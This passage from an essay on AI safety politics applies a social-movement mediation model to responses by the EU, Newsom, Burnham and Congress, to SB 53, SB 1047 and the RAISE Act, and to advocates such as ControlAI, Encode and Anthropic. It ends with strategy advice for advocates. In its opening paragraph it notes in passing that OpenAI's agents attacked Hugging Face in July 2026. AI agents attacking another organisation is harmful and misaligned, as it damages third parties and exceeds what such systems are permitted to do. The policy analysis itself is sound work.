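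Events do not explain officials' choices. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Commission used its existing powers to demand information from companies, Newsom ordered proposals for stronger rules, Andy Burnham sought an international agreement, and Congress passed nothing. They all faced the same shock, so the differences in their responses must come from the officials and institutions themselves. Mythos and the July attack also cannot explain SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which became law before either event.

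Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the California bills. The sponsors of SB 1047 claimed that 77 percent of voters supported it. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a partisan account by a supporter of the bill on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a possibly fairer poll, with wording both sides agreed on, that found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Opinion may matter more once voters rank AI among their main concerns, which they did not yet do in 2026.

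Industry consent is the strongest rival explanation. Sunak's testing program, the Seoul commitments and Trump's framework all relied on companies' cooperation. In California and New York, the governors signed bills after legislators removed the duties that companies disliked most. Opponents also had access to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to him to work against SB 1047, according to Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

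But companies do not have a complete veto. The EU made its rules binding over objections from Mistral and much of the industry, and the US government shut down Anthropic's models without asking the company. One company's consent is also not enough to pass a law. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft safety bill (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026), but Congress has not passed it.

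The consent explanation also overlaps with the model, since companies influence officials by changing what those officials expect to gain or lose. A clearer test would be whether sympathetic officials could pass a strict American law that every leading developer opposed. If they did, industry consent would look much less important.

### Whether AI safety advocates are challengers

The model's predictions may not apply to this field at all, because they concern challengers, not business or professional groups. Amenta and colleagues also say that challengers need large numbers of committed people to have influence.

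Encode, which began as a youth organization, is fairly close to being a challenger. ControlAI is a less certain case. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, but about a quarter are British, and mailing-list subscribers are less committed than the members of the Townsend Plan's local clubs were. In early 2026, ControlAI had at most 15 full-time employees. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

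Anthropic is not a challenger, although it has funded a group that wants stronger rules and has lobbied for some itself. Its interests can also differ from its allies' interests. Its draft bill would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners had asked Congress to let states go beyond federal rules.

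Pettinicchio (2017), in *Elites, Policy, and Social Movements*, describes the field better than the mediation model does. In his account, outsiders work with officials who share their goals, and people move between institutions and activism. This fits a field where advocacy groups draft amendments for MPs and former company employees testify to their committees. But his account gives less guidance than the model about which tactics will work in which setting.

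AI safety advocacy is therefore best seen as an alliance between a small group of challengers and professional advocates, wealthy donors and at least one company. The model still seems useful to such an alliance as a guide to political context. It is a less certain guide to assertive action, because money may not frighten officials as much as organized voters do.

### What advocates should do

Under the mediation model, advocates should not rely on briefings to win a far-reaching law when few officials are sympathetic. They should ask for something modest, such as incident reports or whistleblower protection, while they recruit voters whose support opponents would risk losing. ControlAI's meetings are still a good way to find future sponsors. This advice would look wrong if Burnham's government adopted a ban like Sobel's after more private briefings, with no new incident and no sign of electoral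 pressure. It would also look wrong if well-organized voters campaigned on AI in several districts and their representatives did not change position.

Advocates should have a successor ready before a champion leaves, and should protect what the champion achieved. In the pension study, generous benefits lasted only where a mobilized movement helped to defend them. Wiener's supporters cannot assume that SB 53 will stay effective just because it is a statute. They need another California legislator to sponsor improvements in 2027, and enough support to stop a new governor from weakening the law. If the state strengthened SB 53 over the next few years without a committed sponsor or an active campaign, champions and movements would matter less than the model predicts. If an active campaign failed to prevent the law's repeal, advocates would have reason to doubt that mobilization protects laws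 on catastrophic AI risk.

When allies hold no veto point, winning over one committee chair helps more than adding several cosponsors. If the chair won't support the proposal, advocates can take it to a state or agency where they have better access, or concentrate on blocking harmful bills. The 99–1 vote in July 2025 showed that senators who agree on little else can defeat a proposal together.

The next Congress will test this advice, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January 2027. Advocates should record now which likely chairs have supported testing or audits. If those chairs hold markups and the others do not, despite the same lobbying, that would be good evidence for the model. Control of the agenda would matter less than the model suggests if chairs with supportive records take no action on frontier bills despite a strong campaign, or if a bill like S. 2938 becomes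 law over its committee chair's objection because it had enough cosponsors.
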